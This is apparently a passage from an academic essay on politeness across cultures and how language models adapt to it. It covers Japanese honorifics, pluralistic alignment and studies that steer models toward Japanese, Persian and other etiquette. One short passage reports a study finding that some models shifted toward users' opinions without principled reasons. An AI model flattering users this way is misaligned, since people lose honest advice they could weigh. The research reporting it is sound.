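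Sachiko Ide's *Formal Forms and Discernment* (1989) added a distinction between volition and discernment, or *wakimae*. Volition is choosing a polite strategy to achieve something, such as joking before asking a favour. Ide thinks Brown and Levinson described this well. Discernment is choosing forms because a situation calls for them, as people do when they dress for a funeral. Speakers who do this show that they know their place and role. Later, in *Roots of the wakimae aspect of linguistic politeness*, Ide traced *wakimae* partly to a sense of self that distinguishes insiders from outsiders.

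Yueguo Gu raised similar doubts, based on evidence from Chinese, in *Politeness Phenomena in Modern Chinese* (1990). *Is Self-Denigration Polite or Impolite in Modern Chinese Interpersonal Interaction?* (Zhou and Zhang, 2019) lists his seven maxims of politeness, one of which is to lower oneself. In a traditional exchange of names, one person asks for the other's "honourable surname" and the other may reply with "my humble surname". Gu also observed that a Chinese host who keeps pressing a guest to stay for dinner is normally being polite, even though this interferes with the guest's freedom to leave. For Gu, politeness is a set of social norms as well as a means of getting what one wants.

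### One sentence at three levels

Matsumoto's clearest evidence is the sentence "Today is Saturday", which makes no request of anyone. *The importance of "place" in Japanese politeness* (Haugh, 2005) reproduces three ways of saying it. The last column of the table lists typical listeners.

| Japanese | Level of the ending | A typical listener |
|---|---|---|
| *Kyoo wa doyoobi da.* | Plain | A close friend |
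| *Kyoo wa doyoobi desu.* | Polite | A stranger or a colleague |
| *Kyoo wa doyoobi de gozaimasu.* | Very formal | A customer in an expensive shop |

*Kyoo* means "today", *wa* marks it as the topic, and *doyoobi* means "Saturday". Only the ending, which corresponds to "is", changes with the listener, and the sentence states the same fact whichever ending is used. A speaker can't avoid the choice by leaving the ending out, because the shortened sentence sounds casual in conversation.

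With other verbs, speakers can also lower themselves. "I'll go" can be *watashi ga iku* (plain) or *watashi ga ikimasu* (polite), but in *watashi ga mairimasu* the speaker replaces the ordinary verb with a humble one. The right choice doesn't depend only on a fixed order of rank. In one of Haugh's examples, a secretary uses humble forms about his own boss when someone outside the company telephones, because the boss then belongs to the secretary's side. A model drafting that secretary's e-mails would have to account for the reader's employer as well as rank.

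Mayumi Usami has argued that Brown and Levinson's theory can explain these endings, because a more powerful listener raises the total weight in their formula and so calls for a politer form. The formula does give a higher total for a boss than for a friend, even when the imposition is zero. Haugh objects that the total is supposed to measure a threat to face, and that nobody has explained how telling a boss what day it is threatens anyone's face.

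Pizziconi agrees that Japanese speakers use honorifics where there is no threat, but rejects the claim that a wish for personal territory is foreign to them. She cites Akio Kamio's finding that speakers of both Japanese and English soften statements about matters that belong to someone else. When a friend is overexcited, for example, a Japanese speaker may say so in the form of a question. Pizziconi concludes that people in both cultures want approval and freedom from imposition, but differ over what counts as a loss of face and how openly they must attend to it.

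Her criticism weakens the idea that Japanese manners rest on a wholly different conception of the person, but it does not affect the evidence from the endings, which is enough to raise a problem for language models.

### Why no default is neutral

Even with no cultural instruction, a model writing Japanese has to use some sentence ending, and users will interpret it by the conventions they know. Using the plain *da* means addressing a stranger as a friend, while using the polite *desu* keeps a distance that a teenager looking for a chatty companion may find stiff.

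English speakers have fewer compulsory markers but face a similar difficulty. A reply that begins "Hi Tom!" implies a different relationship from one that begins "Dear Mr Baker", and Tom may find a reply with no greeting curt. Buss's general explanation is that there are endless ways to refrain from killing someone but only a few ways to assure him that he matters, and most encounters call for something fairly specific. Leaving out an expected courtesy is therefore likely to seem rude.

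It goes too far to say that every Japanese sentence expresses a judgement of rank. Two strangers can both use *desu* whatever their positions, so a speaker who picks it has chosen a degree of formality without necessarily ranking anyone. Rank is harder to avoid when a speaker uses humble verbs, or when one person uses plain forms and expects polite ones back. Japanese newspapers use a plain written style without implying that their readers are close friends, because the writer is not addressing anyone in particular. That style is close to neutral, but it is less suitable for a chatbot, which answers one person at a time.

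A default can be a choice even if it came from training and nobody at the company ever discussed it. A company that knows what the default is, and could change it with one sentence in a system prompt, is responsible for leaving it alone. It could still have good reasons to keep the default. For example, *desu* is a sensible way to address an unknown adult, even though it isn't neutral.

### One value in many forms

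People who want to adapt manners can accept almost all of this without changing their position. David Hume noted that a Spanish host left his house before his guest, to show that he was leaving the guest in charge, while hosts in other countries went out last as a mark of respect. Buss quotes the passage to show that the forms are arbitrary but the message is the same. A guest who didn't know the custom would miss the compliment, and a Spaniard abroad might take offence at a host who meant to honour him.

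On this reasoning, a model that refuses to switch between the two customs will sometimes express the wrong value. When GPT-4.5 kept a Japanese supervisor's first name in a translated e-mail, it risked conveying a familiarity that the American sender had not intended. Buss says we should depart from our own code of manners when the other person would mistake our courtesy for rudeness, so her argument supports many cultural instructions. Supporters of adaptation have to give up the claim that manners are free of values, but they can say that the model expresses the same respect everywhere, in whatever form people there recognise.

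This reply works less well for forms that express rank. Buss thinks a hierarchical code can still be respectful. Students may owe teachers a deference that teachers don't owe them, as long as the code also gives teachers ways to treat students with respect. But she describes an Indian caste code that required Brahmans to insult people then called untouchable, and required those people to call themselves a "humble dog" when they addressed Brahmans. No one can follow that code and still value equal respect, because it exists partly to deny that the two groups have equal worth.

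Many cases are less clear. Buss discusses the custom that men hold doors open for women but not the reverse. Critics say that the gesture conveys that women are inferior, which would make it disrespectful in itself. Others think that it expresses real respect, and that the fault lies in the false beliefs about women that it reflects and encourages. Both sides can agree that the custom is sexist but disagree about whether the sexism is part of the message. The same question arises when a model follows an instruction to use humbler forms to a director than to a trainee. Buss's argument gives a reason to object if the trainee receives a form that people use to put others in their place, but not if speakers still recognise the form as respectful.

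A company could turn this into a rule that the model may use any local form that shows respect to everyone it addresses. The rule would permit most honorifics and exclude the caste code. But it would not be neutral between cultures, because it assumes that all people have equal dignity. Someone who believes that birth determines how much basic respect a person deserves would say that the company had removed the most important part of the code. Supporters of adaptation can accept that charge, because they wanted some values to stay the same everywhere, but they then have to defend equal dignity as a moral commitment.

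Rules about what people may politely mention cause a different problem, because following them can deprive others of information they would want. Buss considers the rule that we should mind our own business, which discourages us from telling a stranger at a job interview that he has sneezed on his collar, or warning a coworker that others are spreading rumours about her. Suppose a user asks a model to polish a job acceptance letter that mentions a deposit the new employer wants in advance. A model instructed to follow a culture's norms of reticence might correct the grammar without mentioning the risk of fraud.

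Buss's solution is to break the rule courteously. She cites Dorothea Brooke in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, who asks a disgraced doctor about his troubles although her friends think it improper, but avoids giving offence through her tone and tact. The model could likewise apologise for raising a matter the user didn't ask about, use the most respectful forms available, and still say plainly that demands for an advance deposit are a common sign of fraud.

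## The view that models should serve many value systems by design

Even a rule that a model must show respect to everyone rests on a value, equal dignity. Supporters of pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems to serve people with differing values, think no company can avoid choosing among values. They conclude that developers should choose openly and build models that can work with more than one set of norms. People can hold this view whether they think manners express deep values or are mere conventions, because a model's varied users will disagree about both values and conventions.

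### Why one correct answer would not be enough

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) supplies much of the philosophical background for this view. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, Gabriel argues that even a developer who discovered the true moral theory couldn't persuade everyone of it, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live. Building the theory into a powerful technology would impose it on those who disagreed. Gabriel therefore asks which principles people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

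People may already agree on some principles for different reasons, as a Muslim, a Confucian and a secular liberal might each support human rights. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. We can also let people vote, or ask what they would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Human rights are little help in deciding whether an employee should hint or speak plainly. The veil of ignorance may help more, because people who could turn out to be either a manager who expects deference or a trainee who finds it humiliating would have reason to reject a writing assistant that offered only one way of being polite.

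While Gabriel looks for principles that people could share, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, emphasise how societies manage without shared values. Members of a society may disagree about fundamental things, but courts, legislatures and a shared sense of what is appropriate keep their conflicts in check. Standards of appropriateness vary with the setting and are often arbitrary. A community maintains them by approving of people who follow them and disapproving of people who don't.

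Leibo and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Michael Walzer, argue that people don't easily notice which parts of their morality are local and which other cultures share. People feel a breach of the local parts as strongly as a breach of the shared ones. This fits the respondents in Bhubaneswar who thought it wrong for a son to use his father's first name.

Some of these norms are hard to put in an instruction. For example, people know how close to stand in conversation but can't state a common standard. Leibo and colleagues expect written rules to work best for broad bans, such as one on obscenity, and less well for details that depend on context. They propose that a provider supply a base model with basic safeguards, and that communities and app developers adapt copies to their own standards. A comedy-writing assistant for a religiously conservative country could then differ from one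 for a secular country.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Much other work on pluralistic alignment is about how a single model could serve people who disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives three definitions, each with a condition that a model can meet or fail to meet. In the formulas, x is a question and y is an answer.

- Overton pluralism requires the model to present every reasonable answer and no unreasonable ones. If W(x) is the set of reasonable answers to x, the model's output must equal W(x). The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.
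- Steerable pluralism requires the model to adopt a specified perspective faithfully. For each perspective a on a permitted list, the answer to x given a must be consistent with a, or follow from it. The perspective can be a value, a school of thought or a culture.
- Distributional pluralism requires the model to give each answer as often as a chosen population does. If M is the model and G the population, then P_M(y | x) ≈ P_G(y | x) for every answer y.

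A cultural instruction is a request for steerable pluralism. The other two kinds are alternatives to it, and they lead to quite different replies.

### Refusing to work at the weekend

A user might ask, "My manager wants me to work this weekend. How do I refuse?" In this hypothetical example, 70% of people in the user's society favour an indirect refusal, such as "This weekend is a little difficult for me", and 30% favour a plain one, such as "I can't work this weekend."

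| Kind of pluralism | What the model gives the user | When it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | One answer that explains both refusals and offers a wording for each | The answer includes both and adds nothing unreasonable |
| Steerable, with the instruction "Follow the norms of people here who prefer plain speech" | "I can't work this weekend." | People who favour plain refusals accept it as one of theirs |
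| Distributional | An indirect wording in about 70 of 100 runs and a plain one in about 30 | The shares match those in the society |

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) splits the Overton test into two measures. Coverage is the share of reasonable answers that the model includes, and validity is the share of the model's answers that are reasonable. A model that suggests only the indirect refusal has a coverage of 1/2 and a validity of 1. If it suggests both refusals and also "Say yes and don't turn up", its coverage rises to 1 but its validity falls to 2/3. A developer therefore can't pass the test just by making a model list more options.

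The steerable version depends on how precisely someone describes the perspective. An instruction to "prefer plain speech" is precise enough here, but "follow local norms" isn't, because local people disagree. Sorensen and colleagues note that naming a population can leave the right answer ambiguous, and suggest that the model may then need to present a range of answers, as an Overton model would.

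Distributional pluralism represents the society accurately but serves individual users poorly. If the model knows nothing about a user's preference, it has a 58% chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) of offering the wording that user prefers. A model that always suggested the indirect refusal would match the user's preference 70% of the time, although it would never suit the minority. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating populations, such as to try out a survey, and say it may be undesirable in settings such as customer support.

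Matching the overall shares can also hide errors about particular groups. Suppose the older half of a population favours the indirect refusal 90% of the time and the younger half favours it 50% of the time, for an average of 70%. A model that reversed the groups, suggesting the indirect form to 50% of older users and 90% of younger ones, would match that average. Wu and Bodhwani use a similar invented case to argue that developers must say whose preferences they are trying to match.

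Overton pluralism is especially hard to apply to manners. A model can present two opposing views on euthanasia without choosing between them. It can also describe two tones for a refusal, but it has to write that description in one tone. In Japanese, for example, it would still have to choose sentence endings that mark a level of politeness toward the user.

The difficulty is greater when the model itself refuses a request. If a customer asks for a refund after the deadline, a company's chatbot can hint that this may be difficult or say plainly that it can't be done. If it does both, the hint no longer softens the refusal. A model helping someone write to a manager can avoid the problem by offering two drafts or asking which style the user wants, but a model speaking for itself has to pick a manner, so in practice its designers must either steer it or accept a default.

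### What people preferred and what models offered

A default would matter less if it already reflected the range of what people want. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) with about 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests to a chatbot, on topics such as travel and writing, and chose one of four replies to each.

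The researchers had prepared three of the four replies to differ in values. Two leaned toward opposite ends of a scale, and the third was balanced. The fourth was an ordinary reply from Llama 3.3. The analysis used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the long-running World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy.

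In all five countries, people's average scores clustered around the balanced position, but many people leaned toward each of the four combinations of values. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 commercial and open models released by 2025. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expression side, and their range included only 41% of the human scores. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

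The gap may be somewhat smaller than reported. The main analysis left out cases where people preferred the ordinary Llama reply, and the GPT-4o judge that scored the models' answers was right 80% to 91% of the time on labelled examples. The study gives good evidence that these models favoured some values over others by default, but it can't show whether their politeness norms were equally narrow, because it didn't measure the politeness of the replies.

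Zhang and colleagues also identify a problem with a common training method, in which developers show people several replies to the same request, ask which is best, and train the model on the choices. This teaches the model nothing about a preference that none of the replies satisfies. In their example, a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular reply. If every candidate reply is secular, religious participants can't express their preference.

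They solve this by making the candidates differ. When they generated four replies separately, only 15% of the sets, on average, contained a traditional reply and 30% a survival one. When they asked a single model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", these figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively-correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. They then fine-tuned models on the more varied sets to favour a particular value, and the tuned models beat the originals on that value in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Models tuned on the usual sets won at a rate close to chance.

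Using this method, Zhang and colleagues collected and released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. They aim to give developers the information needed to learn what different people want, and they don't recommend deploying models that serve only one of the values they tested. The same method could help with manners, because people who prefer a hint can't teach the model to give one if every candidate refusal is equally direct.

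### Oppressive perspectives

A model that can adopt any perspective can also adopt an oppressive one. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that this is a serious problem for pluralistic alignment, because many harmful views have wide support. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. In the World Values Survey, fewer than half the respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe is never justifiable. A model that reflected such views could help people act on them.

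Kazeev and Phan want developers to set a fixed floor before allowing any adaptation. A model should aim to be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and may adapt freely above that floor. They treat formality and language as surface matters and count direct versus indirect communication among the legitimate differences between cultures, so they would not object to either refusal in the weekend example. Their honesty rule might still restrict what the model does on its own initiative. They accept a persuasive sales pitch but not an invented testimonial, and by the same reasoning a model could write a vague refusal but shouldn't make up a sick aunt as an excuse.

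Supporters of pluralism accept some limits. Sorensen and colleagues say developers may need to disallow some perspectives, such as hate speech. Gabriel thinks constraints on oppressive practices may be necessary even where those practices have widespread local support. Leibo and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an extremist social network instructs its customised chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They see no single answer to when the provider of the base model should intervene. Supporters of pluralism thus disagree with Kazeev and Phan mostly about how to choose the limits and how much priority to give them.

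Kazeev and Phan reply to the charge that their own floor is Western by pointing to checks that don't depend on popularity, such as testing facts against reality and competence against results. These checks give them a clear reason to reject Holocaust denial, but they work less well for degrading manners. The caste code, for example, required some people to call themselves a "humble dog". A model could write such a greeting for a user without misstating any fact, and the greeting might achieve what the user wanted. Where no law forbade it, the four parts of the floor would offer little basis for excluding it. A developer who wants to exclude it needs a further commitment to equal dignity.

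### Who counts as reasonable

Overton pluralism, in which a model presents all reasonable answers, faces a related objection because someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence supports it without settling the question, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. They suggest that developers could survey people and set a minimum level of support, or filter answers by some other rule.

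In the weekend example, a minimum of 20% would include the plain refusal and a minimum of 40% would exclude it. The survey results can't determine which minimum is right. A low minimum could also admit answers with little merit and make a weak position look as respectable as a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest telling users how much support each answer has. Users could then learn that most people in the society would hint but a sizeable minority would refuse plainly, which is more useful than an unranked list.

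This makes the standard visible but not neutral. Gabriel's fair procedures can't make it neutral either, since they rest on the belief that people are free and equal. Pluralists can accept this because they object to hidden standards, and people can examine and dispute a published minimum of 20%. How much that helps depends on who has the authority to change the minimum.

### Imitating a culture

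A model can also respond strongly to an instruction without following it well. Suppose that a model suggests the indirect refusal 40% of the time by default, and every time once a prompt names the society. Its behaviour has changed by 60 percentage points. But the target was 70%, so the model was 30 points too low before and is 30 points too high afterwards. Wu and Bodhwani propose a measure that catches this:

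Δ = (distance from the target before steering) − (distance from the target after steering)

Here Δ = 30 − 30 = 0. The instruction has turned a tendency into a stereotype without bringing the model any closer to the people named in it.

A model may give the right answers for the wrong reasons. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) looked for this in decisions by organisations. They used 1,000 rulings by the European Court of Human Rights to estimate how much weight the court gave to each of 45 features of a case. They then had ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, decide the same cases, and estimated the models' weights in the same way. They compared the models' weights with the court's on a scale where 1 means the same pattern, 0 means no relation and −1 means the opposite pattern.

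Without guidance, the models scored between −0.21 and 0.84. When the researchers described the court's weights in the prompt, GPT-5.4-nano rose from −0.21 to about 0.70, so steering can change how a model decides as well as what it concludes. Steering worked much less well on old German decisions about consumer credit, where none of the five models tested rose above 0.21. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68%, yet the two were about equally accurate, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

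The credit models gave more weight to ordinary financial information when told that the bank had used it, but they didn't do the same for whether an applicant was a foreign worker, which the bank had also used. This could mean that their training made them resist discrimination, which would partly answer the worry about oppressive perspectives. But Weller and Barkett can't rule out that the models were bad at adopting the bank's policy, and all five performed near chance on the task.

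Their method would suit politeness because Brown and Levinson's formula also adds up separate considerations. Researchers could ask people in a society to choose refusals for many situations, estimate how much distance, power and imposition each affect the choice, and compare the result with a model's choices. A model that had learned only to hint when refusing managers would do well with most managers but go wrong with one who was an old friend.

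It would hardly matter that a model was imitating if it chose suitable polite forms in unfamiliar situations, since an outsider can follow etiquette correctly without caring about it. Imitation is riskier when a user wants advice on whether to refuse at all. A model might reach the usual local conclusion in familiar cases but ignore a consideration, such as the user's health, that would change a local person's mind.

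### Agreeing with everyone

In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that a model could pass tests of pluralism across its users and still fail each individual user. For example, it might agree with one user who says that hints are dishonest and with another who says that plain refusals are rude. Together, its replies represent both views, but neither user has heard a reason to reconsider.

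Vishwarupe and colleagues want a model to acknowledge the limits of the view it expresses, point out conflicts with other reasonable views, and change its position only when someone gives it a good reason. In a small test on contested questions, they found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to move toward the user's opinion, often without a principled reason. They accept that their scoring requires somebody to decide which reasons are good, just as somebody has to decide which views are "reasonable".

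The proposal combines easily with steering in the weekend example. If the user insists on a plain refusal, the model can write one and add that many people in the office would find it abrupt. But when a company has chosen the manner of reply in a system prompt, the user may not know that there was a choice, and the model would need permission to mention it.

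## Does naming a culture make a model polite in that culture's way?

Naming a culture in a prompt usually moves a model's responses toward that culture's norms of politeness, but often not very far. Stating the norm tends to move them further. The effect also depends on the kind of politeness. GPT-4.5 switched from first names to surnames once a prompt identified a supervisor as Japanese, while five models playing scenes set in Iran missed most of the ritual courtesies that Iranians would expect.

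### Manners without an instruction

An instruction to follow a culture's norms has to change the model's default politeness. Zhao and Hawkins (2025) studied this default in English in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*. In their scenes, someone asks the speaker for an opinion on work such as a presentation or a song, which the speaker privately rates from zero to three hearts. The speaker wants to be informative, kind, or both. The researchers had 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) write what the speaker would say, then asked 156 evaluators to compare the replies.

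The evaluators preferred the model's reply to the person's in 66% of comparisons, so the models were good at sounding polite, but they used a different mix of strategies than people did. When the speaker liked the work, people relied on compliments and other positive politeness and used less negative politeness, such as hedging. The models also gave more compliments as the rating rose, but they kept hedging. Zhao and Hawkins warn that a listener could take hedged praise for faint praise, though they didn't test this.

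An easier version of the task offered eight fixed replies, such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible". GPT-4o's choices correlated with people's at 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. When the speaker's only goal was to inform, people often called a poor performance bad, but models sometimes chose the softer wording. An instruction to be more direct therefore has to counteract a tendency to soften criticism, at least in these models.

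Models also have a cultural slant when no culture is named. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours were in ten situations each. They had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the same 150 combinations, first for each named society and then with no society named. With no society named, three of the models gave ratings closest to the ones they gave for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest.

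The ratings each model gave when no culture was named were closer to its portrayal of Americans than to Americans' actual survey answers. When those ratings were compared with each society's survey answers, the United States was not especially close, ranking between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies, depending on the model.

Models show a similar slant in ordinary conversations. *Cultural Compass* (2026) checked replies from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash against etiquette norms from many countries. All three models broke some norms, but broke those of countries such as the United States, Britain and Sweden less often than those of China or South Korea.

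### An e-mail to a Japanese supervisor

In the translation study by Tenzer and colleagues, some parts of politeness changed readily and others hardly at all. The five e-mails asked for a deadline extension, declined an event outside working hours, disagreed with a timeline, apologised for sending wrong data, and thanked a supervisor for approving a proposal. GPT-4.5 translated each e-mail under all three prompts, and a native Japanese speaker counted the politeness markers in the 15 translations. The table gives the totals for each prompt's five translations.

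| Marker | English originals | "Translate" only | Audience named | Norms stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Words that intensify, as in "terribly sorry" | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Apology before an imposition | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Self-deprecation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Attempts to secure agreement in advance | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last row covers phrases such as "Thank you for your understanding", which take the supervisor's agreement for granted. Americans use them freely, but they can seem presumptuous in Japanese, and GPT-4.5 dropped them when told who the reader was. Other changes appeared without any cultural instruction. The originals used "I" or similar wording to put the speaker forward 19 times, but the plain translations never did, because Japanese writers normally omit such pronouns.

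Directness changed only slightly, and not consistently. The researchers had ranked each statement of purpose on a scale from an open "I'm asking you to" to a mild hint, and expected each fuller prompt to push the e-mails toward hints. In the longest prompt, they even told GPT-4.5 that Japanese communication is often indirect and avoids direct refusals. Yet the coder found only one mild hint in the 15 translations. GPT-4.5 surrounded the requests with humbler language but made them about as openly as before.

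This may reflect the task more than the model. A translator who turns a request for two more days into a hint risks losing the request, which may explain why GPT-4.5 kept it explicit. A model writing a refusal from scratch might respond more strongly to the same paragraph. The counts are also tiny, with four to six coded statements in each set of e-mails.

Tenzer and colleagues then asked 50 native speakers of Japanese to rate all the translations on seven-point scales. The average rating for appropriateness, which combined politeness, directness and formality, was 5.52 for the plain translations, 5.72 when the prompt named the audience and 5.83 when it stated the norms. Both cultural prompts scored reliably higher than the plain one, but the 0.11 difference between them could easily be chance. Readers' average willingness to comply with the e-mails was 5.41, 5.55 and 5.64 in the same order,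 and only the prompt that stated the norms scored reliably higher than the plain one.

The researchers conclude that a single line about the audience gives most of the benefit. But their middle prompt did much more than name Japan. It told the model to act as an experienced translator who knew Japanese business etiquette, gave the ranks of sender and reader, and asked for a polite and respectful tone. The small gap between the two cultural prompts therefore doesn't show that naming a country works nearly as well as stating its norms. Japanese business e-mail is also a favourable case because training data contains plenty of it, and the researchers expect that less well-documented languages will need fuller instructions.

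The raters never saw the English originals, so they could judge whether a translation sounded right but not whether it said what the sender had meant. They had no way to notice that GPT-4.5 had added an admission of fault to one request.

### When the polite reply is a refusal

Taarof is a harder test, because the expected reply is often the opposite of what a polite English speaker would say. Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave five models 450 scenes and had GPT-4 judge whether each reply did what Iranians would expect. GPT-4's verdicts matched a human's on 94% of a sample of 50 replies. For comparison, 11 native speakers of Persian, 11 heritage speakers (who grew up with the language abroad) and 11 non-Iranians answered 30 of the scenes.

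| Who answered | Fitting replies where taarof was due | Fitting replies where it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34% to 42% | 76% to 93% |

The models appear to have done about as well as people with no background in taarof, though the human figures are rough because each group had 11 people. Native speakers departed from the expected reply nearly one time in five, so 100% would be an unrealistic target.

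The models were polite by ordinary standards. When a co-worker offered some of his lunch, for example, Llama 3 thanked him warmly and asked what he had, although an Iranian would expect it to decline first. Polite Guard, an automatic politeness classifier, rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of them fitted Persian norms. A company that used such a classifier to check its cultural instruction could wrongly conclude that the instruction was working.

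A more specialised check can also mislead. *LoCar* (2026) tests in-car assistants that a developer can set to a particular level of Korean formality. It reports that models used as judges confused two neighbouring polite styles, *haeyo* and *hapsyo*. When the researchers added a simple program that checked sentence endings, agreement with human judges on honorifics rose from 0.69 to 0.94. Such a program can't judge norms that don't show in sentence endings, such as whether a guest should have refused the tea.

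To test how much the country's name contributed, Gohari Sadr and colleagues also removed the words "in Iran" from the scenes where taarof was due. This hardly changed the scores of the three larger models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3). Llama 3's score fell by 11.7 percentage points, and the score of Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with further training on Persian text, fell by 4.5.

Translating the scenes into Persian had a much larger effect. GPT-4o gained 33.1 points, and DeepSeek V3 gained 32.0, rising from 36.6% to 68.6%. Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25.2 points, Llama 3 gained 12.8 and Dorna 11.0. The larger models had evidently learned a lot about taarof that they didn't use when the scene was in English. This is encouraging for a company whose customers write in Persian, but it doesn't help an English speaker who wants advice on answering an Iranian colleague. Asking the model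 to reply in English as a native speaker of Persian might not produce the same gain, since Won and Hu found that such personas lead to different answers than the language itself does.

All five models did best with gifts, perhaps because their training data contains many examples of people refusing a gift at first, which is also customary in Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette. They did worst with requests and compliments. For example, a footballer who has just scored the winning goal is expected to play down an opponent's praise, but Llama 3 replied that the team had deserved its victory.

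### Teaching by example

In the same study, one training method closed most of the gap between Llama 3 and native speakers. The model initially scored 37.2% on test scenes where taarof was expected. Putting 12 worked examples in the prompt, one for each topic, raised its score to 57.6%. Fine-tuning, or further training, on suitable replies instead brought it to 59.0%. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one, raised it to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' 81.8%.

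In the test scenes where taarof was out of place (27, judging by the reported percentages), Llama 3 responded correctly in 17 before preference training and 19 afterwards, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. The sample is small, however, and GPT-4 wrote many of the training pairs and judged the results, which could have favoured replies in its own style.

Some mistakes remained after the training. In one scene, an elderly man offers strawberries to a child. The child should decline at first, but a fine-tuned Llama 3 had the child accept at once. A model can also give the expected reply for a bad reason. GPT-4o, for example, insisted on paying for a meal on the grounds that the man should pay.

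### A country, a value or a rule

In *NORMAD*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) more cleanly separated naming a culture from stating its norm. They took etiquette norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website, and used GPT-4 to turn them into 2,633 short scenes that mention no country. In one scene, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed it. The model has to judge whether this was acceptable by answering "yes", "no" or "neutral".

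The researchers varied what else they told the model: only the country, Egypt; the country and a value, such as respect for the host's effort in preparing the meal; or the rule itself, which is to leave a little food on the plate as a sign of abundance. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the three models that did best with the country and value. Guessing would score about 33%.

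| Who answered | Country | Country and value | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55% | 63% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 59% | 82% |
| GPT-4 | 51% | 62% | 88% |
| People | not tested | 92% | 96% |

GPT-4 scored 11 points higher with the value than with only the country, and another 26 points higher with the rule. The human figures come from very small groups. Two graduate students answered with the rule, and for the middle column, three graduate students each from India, China and South Korea judged 12 scenes from their own country. The 92% therefore shows that insiders can work out the norm from a hint, which makes it a fair standard for a model expected to act like an insider.

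The better models did worse on countries such as Saudi Arabia than on English-speaking ones, even when they were given the value. Gifts were the hardest topic here, although they had been the easiest in the taarof scenes. This is probably because refusing a gift at first is a common custom that a model can pick up from several cultures, while the *NORMAD* scenes often depend on a detail of one country's customs, such as the right number or colour of gifts.

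All these models are now old, and choosing between three answers is not the same as speaking. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of newer models, using 9,261 situations also drawn from the Cultural Atlas. In one, a colleague in Thailand presents a project plan with several errors, and the model has to advise someone on how to give feedback. The documented norm is to avoid direct criticism. Two other models judged whether the advice fitted the norm, and human annotators agreed with them about 86% of the time.

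| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Norm without the country | 76.0% | 77.4% | 82.4% |
| Country and norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |

These are fairly small models with freely available weights, so the percentages may not hold for the largest commercial systems. In all three models, though, stating the norm worked better than naming the country, and doing both worked best.

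Naming the country still helped when the prompt already stated the norm, and almost all of that help came with norms that went against the model's usual answer. When a prompt gave such a norm for a country outside the English-speaking world, the models followed it in 61% to 67% of cases if the country was left out and 88% to 92% if it was named. A model that normally recommends frank feedback seems more likely to recommend hinting when it has evidence that people somewhere prefer hints. A company that writes out norms for a model should therefore also name the country they come from.

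Arif and colleagues also tested giving the models a value without naming a country. For the Thai example, the value was that avoiding harm or offence to others is important. The models picked the right one of two options 82% to 94% of the time, but only 61% to 75% of their own advice fitted the norm, which was no better overall than when the country was named. Someone can agree that feedback should not offend and still think a tactful list of errors is fine.

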